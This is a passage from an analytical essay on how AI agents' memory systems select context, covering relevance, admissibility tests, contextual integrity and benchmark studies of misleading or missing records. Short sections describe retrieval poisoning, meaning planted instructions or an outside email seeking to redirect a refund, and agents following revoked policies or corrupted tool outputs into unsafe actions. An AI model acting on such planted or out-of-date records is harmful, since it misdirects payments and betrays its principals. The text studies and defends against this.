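| LightMem | 58.7 | 33.3 | 4.3 | 51.4 | 35.0 |
| MemGPT | 56.3 | 69.7 | 34.7 | 74.6 | 38.3 |
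| MemoryBank | 59.0 | 80.0 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 48.7 |
| SuperMemory | 59.3 | 74.3 | 0.7 | 73.4 | 42.3 |

Every form of memory made answers to factual questions worse. The share of responses that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 18.7% without memory to between 32.0% and 42.7% with the seven systems.

Results vary most on the conflict cases, and much of the variation comes from what each system passes to the reader. SuperMemory supplied the preference without the evidence in 97% of these cases, leaving the reader almost no chance of answering correctly. Plain retrieval supplied both every time and scored 84.3%. A-Mem also supplied both every time, but a weaker reader, Qwen3-8B, answered only 25.9% correctly.

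Xiang and colleagues then told the agent to use preferences only where appropriate and not to let them override evidence. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the full conversation, its accuracy on conflicts rose from 59.7% to 91.3%, but its accuracy on personalisation fell from 60.3% to 43.3%. The instruction made the agent more careful about preferences, including those it should have followed.

Asking "Are you sure?" did more harm, lowering accuracy on conflicts to 34.0% with the full conversation. The researchers conclude that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory, but their figures don't support this well for conflicts, because the share of answers that followed the preference only fell from 40.3% to 40.0%. Most of the lost correct answers must have become wrong or evasive in some other way.

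The experiments included none of the strongest current models, and the gap between the two readers suggests that stronger ones would make fewer of these mistakes. The scores also depend on the researchers' view of which goal should take priority. That view is easy to accept when the user needs accurate figures, but more debatable in another of their examples, where a favourite laptop shouldn't outrank one with better specifications. Someone buying a laptop for themselves may reasonably prefer the familiar one, and an agent that recommended it could serve the buyer's goal better than one that gave the benchmark's answer.

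### An old love of hiking

*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, gives a constructed example in which a user asks for a holiday recommendation. The agent's memory records that the user used to enjoy hiking, later came to prefer beach trips, and is now recovering from a knee injury. A system that retrieves by similarity might return only the love of hiking and recommend a mountain trip. Even an agent with all three facts might give the old preference too much weight.

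All three facts are true, but they have different roles. The love of hiking is in the past, the preference for beaches is current, and the injury rules out strenuous activity. These roles also depend on the request, so if the user asked what they used to do on holiday, hiking would be the right answer.

EvoMemState, the system that the paper introduces, keeps old facts and links them to newer ones that replace or conflict with them. It retrieves the facts most similar to the request, then follows the links to find the rest. A second model writes guidance on which facts apply, in what role and with what priority. The researchers trained this model by rewarding it for the difference its guidance made:

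$$\text{reward} = \text{score with guidance} - \text{score without guidance}$$

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, EvoMemState averaged 57.6% on MemSyco-Bench, against 45.4% for the best of nine other systems. The average fell to 48.7% without the linked facts and to 49.6% without the guidance, so both parts helped. The training data included changed preferences and invented user beliefs that contradicted objective evidence. These are much like the cases in the benchmark, so the results don't show how well the guidance would work on other kinds of conflict, such as one between a customer and a shop.

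### Wishes, interests and considered goals

In the holiday example, the user's latest preference and their health are both reasons to choose the beach. If the user had the same injury but asked for a mountain hike, the agent's designer could judge relevance by the user's stated wishes, by their present interests, or by their considered goals, meaning what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought them over.

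By the standard of stated wishes, trail guides and mountain huts are relevant and the injury isn't, unless the user mentions it. The best argument for this standard is that it leaves the user in control. A stated wish is on record, so the user can correct it and an auditor can check whether the agent followed it. An agent that selects records based on its own view of what is good for the user takes over part of the user's decision, and the user may never find out. But wishes go out of date, as the love of hiking did, and a request rarely covers everything the user would want the agent to consider.

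The injury is highly relevant if the standard is the user's present interests. People consult experts partly to protect themselves from mistakes they can't see. A good pharmacist checks whether a new medicine is safe with the ones a customer already takes, and few customers would want to have to ask. Soergel's argument for measuring searches by performance rather than satisfaction also supports this standard. The standard's weakness is that an outsider's idea of someone's interests can leave out what matters most to them. For example, the hike might be the user's last with an elderly father.

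Considered goals can explain when each of the other standards goes wrong. A wish has less authority if it rests on a false belief, such as a customer's belief that their card is still in their wallet. An outsider's view of someone's interests has less authority if the person understands the risk and has good reasons to accept it. But nobody can observe considered goals directly, so an agent could defend almost any choice of records with the hard-to-disprove claim that the user would have approved on reflection.

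I think considered goals are the best standard for choosing what the agent sees, and stated wishes should usually have priority in what it does. An agent that has seen the injury note can mention it, ask whether the user still wants to hike, and plan the hike if the answer is yes. The agent's guess about the user's considered goals has led only to a question, so a wrong guess does little harm. With the refund, the agent could likewise hold the payment and tell the shop about the theft report. This approach requires a model that can read a record without letting it decide the matter, and the models that Xiang and colleagues tested often let an old preference decide.

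## Admissibility and whether the agent may use a record

A record is admissible if the agent may use it for this principal, for this purpose and at this time. Relevance usually comes in degrees, so a system can compare records by it. A record is either admissible or not, however, and on this view no degree of relevance makes up for inadmissibility. For example, a doctor might have no right to open a stranger's medical file even if she could learn a great deal from it.

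A record can be inadmissible for several reasons. It may belong to someone else, like another customer's refund note. It may be held for a different purpose, as when a customer gives a shop a medical detail to explain a late return and the agent could use it to sell them something. Its owner may have withdrawn or replaced it. Or it may come from a source with no authority to instruct the agent, like an outside email. Rules about ownership and purpose mainly protect other people, while rules about withdrawal and authority mainly protect the principal from a mistake.

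### Yes, no or unresolved

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, turn admissibility into a test with three parts. Scope is whether the record belongs to the right person, account or project. Policy permission is whether the rules in force allow this use of it. Lifecycle is whether the record's state, such as current or replaced, suits the request. Each part gets a 1 for yes, a 0 for no or a question mark for unresolved. If n is scope, g is permission and ℓ is lifecycle, a record's admissibility is

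$$a = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any of } n, g, \ell \text{ is } 0 \\ 1 & \text{if all three are } 1 \\ ? & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A record is inadmissible if the answer to any part of admissibility is "no", even if other parts are unresolved. For example, another person's record stays inadmissible whatever the system learns about permission. If some parts are unresolved and the rest are "yes", admissibility is unresolved. The same rule combines admissibility with relevance, so a record is usable only if it is both relevant and admissible.

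The lifecycle part depends on the request as well as the record. In one case that Wang and colleagues examined, a user wants an out-of-office reply for a trip to Lisbon. An earlier record gives the departure date as March 7, and a later one confirms that the original March 14 flight is going ahead. The earlier record is inadmissible because the reply needs the current departure date.

In another case, a user asks how the timing of their metformin, a diabetes drug, has changed. The user first took it at breakfast and dinner, then at breakfast and with an afternoon snack, and then at breakfast and dinner again. The agent needs the replaced records to answer. If it saw only the oldest and newest, it would conclude that nothing had changed.

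| State of the record | "What is true now?" | "How did it change?" |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | Yes |
| Out of date or replaced | No | Yes |
| Unknown | Unresolved | Unresolved |

A store that deletes old records can answer questions about the present but not about the past. A store that keeps old records needs a way to exclude them when the request is about the present.

The designer must also decide what to do with unresolved records. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a similar test, in which a document's classification, access list, scope and purpose must all fit. The result is always yes or no, so missing information has to count as one or the other. When a record's status is uncertain, the system in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) keeps the record if it is a constraint or current preference and excludes it if it is a belief or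 unverified fact.

That policy guards well against rumours, but it could also exclude the theft report, which is unverified. With the payoffs used earlier, the shop should hold the refund if the report makes theft more than about 5.7% likely. It would be better to decide unresolved cases by comparing the harm from wrongly admitting a record with the harm from wrongly excluding it.

### Searching only the right person's records

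Wang and colleagues used 3,767 queries from RHELM and MemOps, two public benchmarks for long-term memory, to test the effect of scope. Each query comes with a list of the records needed to answer it, and the records belong to 87 user profiles. They ranked records by similarity twice, once across all users' records and once across only those of the user the query concerned.

| | Everyone's records | The right person's records |
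|---|---|---|
| Average share of required records in the top 20 (recall) | 0.432 | 0.533 |
| Share of queries with at least 80% of required records in the top 20 | 0.237 | 0.311 |
| Similarity comparisons per query | 90,122 | 1,551 |

Restricting the search to the right person's records couldn't have lowered recall, because all the required records were among them and removing other people's records could only move the required ones up the list. The experiment therefore measures how much the restriction helps. It raised recall considerably, with about a fifty-eighth of the comparisons. A random selection of the same size reduced recall to 0.061, so the gain depended on knowing whose records to search. Even with that knowledge, similarity ranking missed nearly half of the required records.

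With this setup, the experiment also couldn't detect harm from drawing the boundary too narrowly. Suppose the stolen card belongs to someone other than the customer, and the owner reported the theft from their own account. A search limited to the customer's records would miss that report. For this decision, the search should cover the customer's records and whatever else the shop is allowed to check before making a payment, and somebody has to define that scope.

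On a sample of 1,523 queries, three reader models answered 5 to 7 percentage points more questions correctly with the restricted search. This could be because they received more of the required records, fewer of other people's records, or both. Wang and colleagues point out that their comparison can't separate these effects.

### Judging admissibility from the text

An account number can show whose record something is, if the system assigned it reliably. Many stores have no such labels for permission or lifecycle, so a designer might ask a language model to judge these from the text. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 72 cases, allowing a checker to wrongly exclude at most 1% of the required records. GPT-5.6 Sol could stay within that limit only by keeping every record, so it caught no violations. Gemini 3.6 Flash had no setting that met the limit.

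With the settings chosen on separate practice cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23% of the violations and wrongly excluded 5.9% of the required records. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 5% and wrongly excluded 2.0%.

Some of the fault may lie with the labels. Two annotators with doctoral-level training independently judged 207 pairs of records and queries. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

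| Judgment | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Scope | .981 |
| Relevance | .814 |
| Lifecycle state | .670 |
| Prohibited status | .083 |

The annotators agreed on prohibited status for 88% of the pairs, but nearly all of those agreements were on "allowed". In 24 cases only one annotator marked the record as prohibited, and judging from the published figures, both did so in just two. Since the annotators so rarely agreed that a record was prohibited, a checker can hardly be expected to match their labels.

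Unclear labels don't explain all of the models' errors. In a separate set of constructed scenarios, where the researchers had decided which records were admissible, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 27% of the records that should have stayed admissible throughout. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 53% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 59%. The models noticed when a rule had changed but applied the change to records it didn't affect.

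Errors in permission labels do more damage than errors in ownership labels. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the ownership labels, searching only the owner's records still worked at least as well as searching everyone's, though at 20% it didn't. Wrongly marking 2% of records as prohibited made the results worse, on at least one measure, than applying no permission filter. They recommend restricting the search by authenticated ownership first and adding other filters only where the labels those filters use are reliable.

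### Comparing methods at equal recall

A retriever that returns nothing never exposes an inadmissible record, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each method finds. Wang and colleagues therefore go down each method's ranked list until they have found 80% of the required records, and count the inadmissible records up to that point.

Suppose a query has five required records, so the target is four. One method finds the fourth required record at position ten, and those ten records include two that are inadmissible and one whose admissibility is unresolved. Another method returns three records, all admissible, but only one of them is required. The researchers count the second method as having failed because it never reaches the target.

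Unresolved records turn the result into a range. If N records are needed to reach the target, c of them are known to be inadmissible and h are unresolved, then

$$\frac{c}{N} \;\leq\; \text{inadmissible share} \;\leq\; \frac{c + h}{N}$$

The share for the method that succeeded is 2/10 if the unresolved record is admissible and 3/10 if it isn't.

In the main experiment, searching everyone's records gave an average range of 18.7% to 19.5%, and searching only the right person's records gave 11.8% to 12.6%. These averages cover different queries because the restricted search reached the target more often. On the 609 queries where both methods reached it, the upper figure still fell from 19.6% to 11.9%, so the improvement wasn't due to an easier set of queries. Almost all of the improvement came from removing other people's records. With violations of scope ignored, the upper figures were 12.3%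 for the wider search and 12.6% for the restricted one.

A method can still lower its share of inadmissible records by padding the list with records that are admissible but useless. Wang and colleagues guard against this by also reporting the number of violations, which fell from 2.08 to 1.39 per list. Neither measure reflects how serious a violation is, so an out-of-date address counts as much as an email that could redirect a payment.

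### Withdrawn records and unauthorised sources

Many memory systems keep old facts but mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. They loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the revoked policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000.

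Two of the five systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one above the current one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The invented scores in the refund example rank its two policies in the same order.

The agents in this study received only the text of each policy, and the mark showing which one was invalid stayed in the store. The result therefore points to a fault in the memory systems, and doesn't show that models ignore such marks when they can see them. Shen and colleagues also note that checking a record's source wouldn't have helped, because the organisation had written the revoked policy. A system has to check separately that a record comes from somebody with authority and that it is still in force.

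The source matters most when a record contains an instruction, because some people will plant text hoping that a retriever returns it. A claim of authority inside the text is not evidence of authority, since anyone can write one, so the system has to rely on a trustworthy note of where the text came from.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that gives each entry a level of authority, which limits how the agent may use it, and compares that level with the use the request requires. For example, the agent may report what a web page claims but may never treat the claim as its principal's preference. For any use stronger than reporting, the source must also have authority over the party concerned. A model determines the required use from the request alone, so nothing written in an entry can help it qualify for a stronger use. The system filters entries before ranking them by similarity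 and checks again when the agent calls a tool. An entry excluded from one request remains available for others.

### What a jury may hear

Courts face a similar problem, because a judge decides which evidence a jury will hear. Rule 401 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets a low bar for relevance in US federal courts. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and the fact is of consequence in the case. This standard is close to Patrick Wilson's situational relevance, and the theft report would easily meet it.

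Relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. These dangers include unfair prejudice, misleading the jury, wasting time and repeating other evidence. The drafters' notes to *Rule 403* define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. The notes advise the judge to consider whether an instruction to the jury would solve the problem and whether other proof is available.

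Rule 403 is a balancing test, unlike the test of Wang and colleagues, and the word "substantially" makes it favour admission. Other rules depend on what the evidence is for. A party can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because that might discourage owners from making repairs, but can use them to prove who controlled the property. When evidence is admissible for only one purpose, the judge must, if asked, tell the jury to use it only for that purpose. Rule 106 lets a party insist that the jury also hear the rest of a statement if fairness requires it. By analogy, an agent that sees the shop's old policy should also see the current one.

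The comparison with courts fails in three ways. First, a trial has opposing sides, so a lawyer can challenge misleading evidence as soon as the jury hears it. This makes it fairly safe to lean towards admitting evidence. Nobody is there to challenge the email the shop's agent reads, so the agent's designer has less reason to let it use doubtful records.

In court, the parties find the evidence and the judge rules on what they bring, so Rule 403 would not help an agent find a theft report among fifty thousand records.

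A judge can examine inadmissible evidence without passing it on to the jury. An agent's designer could have a second model screen records in the same way, but that model might have the same weaknesses as the one it protects. This is a reason to decide admissibility by a record's source, owner and date wherever possible, rather than by reading its text.

### Contextual integrity

The rules of evidence are mostly about reaching a sound verdict. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is about what people owe to those whose information they hold. It requires information to move in ways that suit the setting it came from (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer.

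Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or confidence. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. When a new practice breaks an established norm, she first presumes in favour of the norm. She then weighs the practice against the norm, considering the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

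Her theory handles the theft report better than a simple rule of ownership. The card's owner reported the theft so that the shop would stop payments to the card. Using the report to hold a refund fits that purpose, even if the refund belongs to another customer, but reading the owner's address out to that customer would not. The shop could allow the first use and prevent the second by having the payment tool send the agent only an instruction to hold the refund.

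Researchers have based several tests of language models on the theory of contextual integrity. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes CIMemories, which gives each invented user more than a hundred stored attributes and labels whether each attribute is appropriate to share in each task. Medical history, for example, is inappropriate to share in a loan application. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary applications and finds that they can share too much while trying to help, with no attacker involved. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that work on language models often borrows the theory's name without its basic principles. The single label that CIMemories uses for each attribute and task is coarser than the full theory, which requires five parameters and a judgment about whether the norm is legitimate.

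The theory has some gaps when applied to an agent's context. It covers only personal information, so it cannot help determine whether a refund policy is still in force. It also concerns flows between parties, and the shop already has the other customer's note, so it is unclear whether the shop's own agent reading the note counts as a flow. Nissenbaum acknowledges a related problem that arises when one company buys another and acquires its data, and says she is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth parameter to cover use.

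*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, addresses this gap by counting two kinds of violation. The first is sharing information inappropriately. The second is information reaching the memory or context of an agent that shouldn't have it, whether or not the agent repeats it. The second kind is worth counting separately because a record can influence a decision without appearing in the answer. The shop's agent might treat one customer more strictly after reading about another, without either customer knowing.

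### The case against excluding evidence

The obvious objection to admissibility rules is that withholding a true and relevant record seems to be a mistake. By Good's theorem, free evidence never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average.

One reply is that evidence has a downside if using it wrongs somebody. A defender of the objection can accept this and still admit the record whenever the benefit outweighs the wrong. But people decide what to reveal partly by predicting who will see it. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. A rule that excludes a useful record today can therefore help ensure that people keep providing honest information in future. Weighing the benefit against the wrong for one refund at a time would miss this effect.

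This argument allows exceptions to some restrictions. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may share information with public health officials against a patient's wishes to contain a disease. But the argument favours writing exceptions in advance and tying them to particular purposes. If an agent could override a restriction whenever a record seemed relevant enough, the people who supplied the records would have no protection when somebody wanted to use them.

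The other reply is that the reader isn't ideal, but the evidence for this is mixed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews several studies of models that follow misleading signals. Models that grade answers moved towards earlier scores they had seen, even when told to disregard them. In another study, agents adopted corrupted tool outputs more than a third of the time for every tool tested, and rarely warned the user of a conflict. But graders often ignored wrong reference answers, so the effect depends on the task and the kind of signal.

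*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional details marked as inadmissible had little influence on the decisions of eight models, even without an instruction to ignore them. Human jurors do worse, since material they should disregard influences them even when they are asked to list it. But an obsolete policy is probably harder for a model to set aside than an emotional story, because the policy looks like something the model should follow.

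Wang and colleagues also tested four models in 16 constructed scenarios, comparing each model's answers with and without a relevant but inadmissible record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash never disclosed the marked content. Including the record raised the disclosure rate by 15.6 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 12.5 for Claude Opus 5, but only DeepSeek's increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. The scorer matched only exact words, so it couldn't detect whether the record influenced the rest of an answer.

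The two replies support different rules as models improve. If a model can reliably tell an old policy from a current one, the shop can admit both with clear labels, and the objection is correct. But better reading doesn't give the agent a right to use another customer's note, so the case for excluding the note is just as strong.

### Records B, C and E

For a refund today, the three-part test gives these results, assuming that the shop has no rule yet about instructions from outside senders:

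| Record | Scope | Permission | Lifecycle | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the replaced policy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C, another customer's refund note | No | No | Yes | No |
| E, the outside email | Yes | Unresolved | Yes | Unresolved |

Record B becomes admissible if the agent needs to know what the shop promised when the customer placed the order. The agent can't tell from the request "Refund order 4417" whether that promise matters. It needs both policies, with their dates, if the old terms still govern the customer's right to a refund, but only the current policy if the change concerned just where the shop may send the money.

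The agent may not use Record C, however closely it resembles the request. If the shop wants its agent to learn from earlier refunds, the shop can write a general guideline that doesn't identify anyone.

Record E belongs to the shop's correspondence and is current, so scope and lifecycle don't exclude it, but its sender has no authority over the shop's money. The shop could let a fraud team, or an agent with no access to payments, read the email as evidence that somebody asked for a change of account. The agent that makes the refund should learn at most that the order needs review.

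Removing B, C and E leaves A, D and F, so with k = 3 the theft report now reaches the agent. In a full-sized store, other admissible articles about refunds would take the report's place.

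## Does the context an agent needs resemble the request?

In the refund example, the record most likely to prevent a loss had the lowest similarity score, but the scores were invented. If this rarely happens with real records, topical similarity works and is easy to compute, and choosing another standard would make little practical difference. Similarity can fail by giving a low score to a record the agent needs or a high score to one that doesn't help.

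### An allergy and a macaron recipe

A user tells an assistant about a tree-nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but neither message mentions almonds. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, call such a pair an implicit association if it meets three conditions:

1. The assistant needs the stored fact to answer safely, correctly or appropriately.
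2. The fact and the request are far apart by the usual measures of words, embeddings and topic.
3. Some background knowledge connects the two.

Green and Harter had argued that records like this matter to human readers. Li and colleagues measured what happens to them in agents' memory systems, using a benchmark of 125 tasks called InMind. Four of the tasks are:

| What the user said earlier | What the user asks about later | What connects them |
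|---|---|---|
| They follow Halal dietary rules | A medicine in capsule form | Gelatin capsules can contain animal products |
| Their application for US residence is pending | A short trip to Canada | Leaving without advance permission can jeopardise the application |
| They are preparing for a pilot's medical exam | Taking antihistamines | The drugs can make flying unsafe |
| They have three young children | A particular chest of drawers | A recall notice warns that it can tip over |

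Public sources such as drug labels and safety regulators support 113 of the connections. Experts wrote the other 12 tasks and checked all 125.

A wrong answer could mean that the system never stored the fact, that the retriever didn't return it, or that the model lacks the knowledge connecting it to the request. To separate these causes, the researchers placed each fact in a long conversation history, followed by 38 more sessions. They asked one question that named the fact's subject, such as what the user was allergic to, and one that didn't, such as the macaron request. As a control, they gave the model, GPT-5-mini, the fact and the indirect request together, with no memory system. They also recorded whether each fact had reached the model's context. The table gives the main results as percentages, and those for the memory systems are with the larger of two embeddings.

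| Setup | Correct on the direct question | Fact in context for the indirect request | Correct on the indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the context | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Profile always in view | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |

None of the six memory systems exceeded 14.4% on the indirect requests, though they answered between 76% and 100% of the direct questions. The systems had mostly stored the facts, and the model could usually connect a fact to the request when it had both. The 16.0% score for plain retrieval overstates what retrieval contributed, because the needed fact reached the context in only 8 of the 125 tasks. At least 12 of the 20 correct answers therefore didn't depend on it. Presumably the model sometimes gave a general warning that happened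 to cover the user's situation.

One of the systems, xMemory, correctly recalled that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. When asked for a macaron recipe, it gave one with 110 grams of almond flour and a mango filling for the user's "mango obsession". It had apparently retrieved the user's love of mango, which resembles a dessert request more than an allergy does.

Enlarging the embeddings from 384 numbers to 3,072 brought slightly more of the needed facts into the context for all six systems, but never more than 12% of those facts. Li and colleagues suggest that an embedding learns a connection between two things only if its training texts often mention them together, which is uncommon for the things that many legal, medical and religious rules connect.

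Letting the system search repeatedly didn't solve the problem either. A-RAG, which can plan and run up to fifteen steps of searching and reading, did worse than plain retrieval. In another of the researchers' examples, a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Searching the store for dangers connected with lilies finds nothing, because the user only mentioned a cat. Searching for whether the user keeps a cat would work, but to think of that search, the model has to recall that lilies poison cats and guess that this user might have one.

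### A profile that is always in view

The last row of the results comes from a much simpler design. After every session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a text file of at most 200 lines about the user, and the system put the whole file in front of every request. Because the model read the whole file, it could connect the allergy with the macarons without a retriever having to select the allergy first.

This design still scored 15.2 percentage points below the control. The file may have lost some of the facts, or the model may have overlooked them among the others. Keeping a profile isn't enough, since MemoryOS also keeps one and rarely had the needed fact in the context. A person or system also has to decide which facts belong in the profile. That is easy for a serious allergy but harder for the make of someone's car, which in one InMind task determines whether a route through rural Montana has enough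 charging stations. A profile also exposes more private information on each turn than a few retrieved records would, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

For the shop, 200 lines might cover one customer, but they can't hold fifty thousand records. A theft report from a different cardholder wouldn't be in that customer's profile.

### How common is the failure?

We can't tell from InMind whether the context an agent needs resembles the request, because Li and colleagues selected its tasks for low similarity. They started with 1,000 candidates that language models had drafted from source documents, and discarded 700 because BM25 or MiniLM, a small embedding model, scored the needed fact as an obvious match for the request. MiniLM is also the smaller of the two embedding models they tested, so its poor results were almost guaranteed. They didn't use the larger one to select tasks, so its results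 are better evidence. Those results show that the failure exists and that these memory systems don't prevent it.

The discarded candidates, however, suggest that needed facts and requests often resemble each other even when somebody tries to keep them apart. The instructions for drafting these candidates prohibited naming the fact, or an obvious synonym, in the later request, yet 70% of them still contained something an ordinary retriever could match. That isn't a rate for real requests either, since no user wrote them.

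The scoring also has weaknesses. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers, and an assistant that warned every user about everything would have lost no marks. These weaknesses could shift the scores by several points, but would hardly account for a gap of nearly seventy.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson found a case of the same problem in the medical literature in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Some articles reported that patients with the syndrome had unusually viscous blood. Other articles, on diet, reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. Swanson could find no article that put these findings together, and he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome, which is not caused by another disease.

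A search for Raynaud's syndrome wouldn't have returned the articles on fish oil, because they didn't discuss it. But a search for blood viscosity could have returned articles of both kinds. Topical similarity would have linked each subject to this middle term, but not to the other subject. In the macaron case, the middle term is almonds, which the model has to supply from its own knowledge. In both cases, somebody has to choose the middle term, and most of the plausible choices don't reveal a useful connection.

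### What people look for besides topic

In the 1990s, several researchers asked people why they had chosen or rejected particular documents. Taemin Park interviewed academics and, in a 1993 paper, traced their choices to what they already knew, the circumstances of the search, and the problem they wanted the documents for. In a study Carol Barry reported in 1994, 18 students and academics marked anything in a document that made them want to pursue or ignore it. She sorted their reasons into 23 criteria in seven groups, which included the document's source, its novelty to the reader and the time the reader had. Schamber had earlier interviewed 30 people who used weather information in their work. When she and Barry compared their results in 1998, they found ten criteria in common, among them accuracy, clarity and how current the information was.

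These lists show that being on topic isn't enough to make a document useful. They show much less about useful documents on other topics, because Barry's participants were choosing among the results of searches on their own subjects and had little chance to mark a document like the theft report. The number of criteria also doesn't measure how often any criterion reversed a choice someone would have made based on topic alone.

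### The similarity assumption

Some programs recommend documents to people while they work, usually on the assumption that anything resembling the current document will be useful. In *Beyond Similarity*, Budzik, Hammond and colleagues (2000) called this the "similarity assumption" and tested it with Watson, a program they had built. Watson observed what someone was writing or reading and searched the web for related pages.

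In the first experiment, Watson's searches returned an average of five relevant pages out of ten, while expert searchers using the same search engine found three. But the participants complained that they had no basis for judging relevance. One of the starting pages was the front page of Yahoo, and it is hard to judge what is relevant to that page without knowing what the user wants to do.

In the second experiment, six researchers each submitted the last paper they had written, and Watson returned about a dozen documents for each paper. The researchers rated every document on how similar it was to their paper and how useful it would have been when they were writing. On average, they considered 48% of the documents similar and 25% useful. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.51, so similarity accounted for about a quarter of the variation in usefulness.

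The averages hide large differences between participants. One researcher judged nine of eleven documents similar but only one useful. Another judged eight documents similar and found all eight useful. A third found more useful documents than similar ones. The study had six participants and used the search technology of 2000, so its percentages mean little for a current agent, but the variation suggests that a retriever's success also depends on the task.

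Their remedy was a program for people writing opinion pieces. If a draft cited Karl Marx, the program replaced "Karl Marx" with "Adam Smith" in the query and searched again, so that the writer would see the opposing view. The search engine still ranked pages by similarity, but the program changed the text the engine compared them with. The designers had needed to know something about arguments to make that change.

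### Passages that look like answers

A useless document costs a human reader some time. For a language model, it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage does this. They gave a model a question and a passage that doesn't answer it, and told the model to give no response if the answer wasn't there. For a question q and a passage p, the distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

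$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p)$$

They then put distracting passages next to a passage that contained the answer. Passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 percentage points, while those below 0.2 lowered it by about 5 points at most. Unhelpful passages near the top of a retriever's list were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, made the unhelpful passages in the top few places even more distracting.

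Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four kinds of unhelpful passage, and those that only discussed a related subject were the least distracting. For example, a small model asked which film has the song "On the Road Again" still answered correctly when given a passage about Willie Nelson's other film songs. When given a passage that described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular wrong answer, it gave that answer. A retriever looks for text that closely matches a question, and a passage containing a wrong answer may match as well as one containing the right answer.

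A passage that resembles the question but doesn't contain the answer can be worse than no passage. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small model called nanochat with the highest-ranked BM25 result that didn't contain the answer. The model was less accurate than with no passage, by 3.2 points on one set of questions and 1.5 points on another.

The shop's replaced policy is a harder case because it was once correct. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied passages that are true but concern the wrong year, place or entity, such as last year's minimum wage. They tested six fairly small open-weight models on 959 multiple-choice questions and looked at the questions each model could already answer. The table shows how often a model switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported.

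| Passage | Alone | With the correct passage as well |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

This supports showing the agent both refund policies, if the text of each gives its dates. The passages in this experiment stated the year, place or entity they concerned, but the models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches when asked whether the true passages applied to the question.

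Agents that use tools are also vulnerable. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added unhelpful text to eleven existing tests, including one in which the model handles customer service for a shop. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored as follows:

| Added text | Average over eleven tests | Shop's customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| A random document | 70.8 | 70.4 |
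| A random chat history | 62.5 | 40.0 |
| Text written to resemble the task without helping | 48.0 | 25.2 |

Text that resembled the task did the most damage on average. A language model had written it for that purpose, so it was probably more misleading than most records in a real store. The random chat histories also did serious harm, and a topical retriever would have kept nearly all of them out, which is evidence for similarity ranking.

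### Why a few are enough

The damage doesn't grow in proportion to the number of misleading passages. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, explain this by the way a transformer divides its attention. Each passage has a score, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the passage with the answer scores 9, on-topic passages without the answer score 8, and unrelated passages score 1. With a hundred other passages in the context, the passage with the answer receives:

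| Other passages | Share of attention for the passage with the answer |
|---|---|
| 100 unrelated | 97% |
| 90 unrelated, 10 on-topic | 21% |
| 100 on-topic | 3% |

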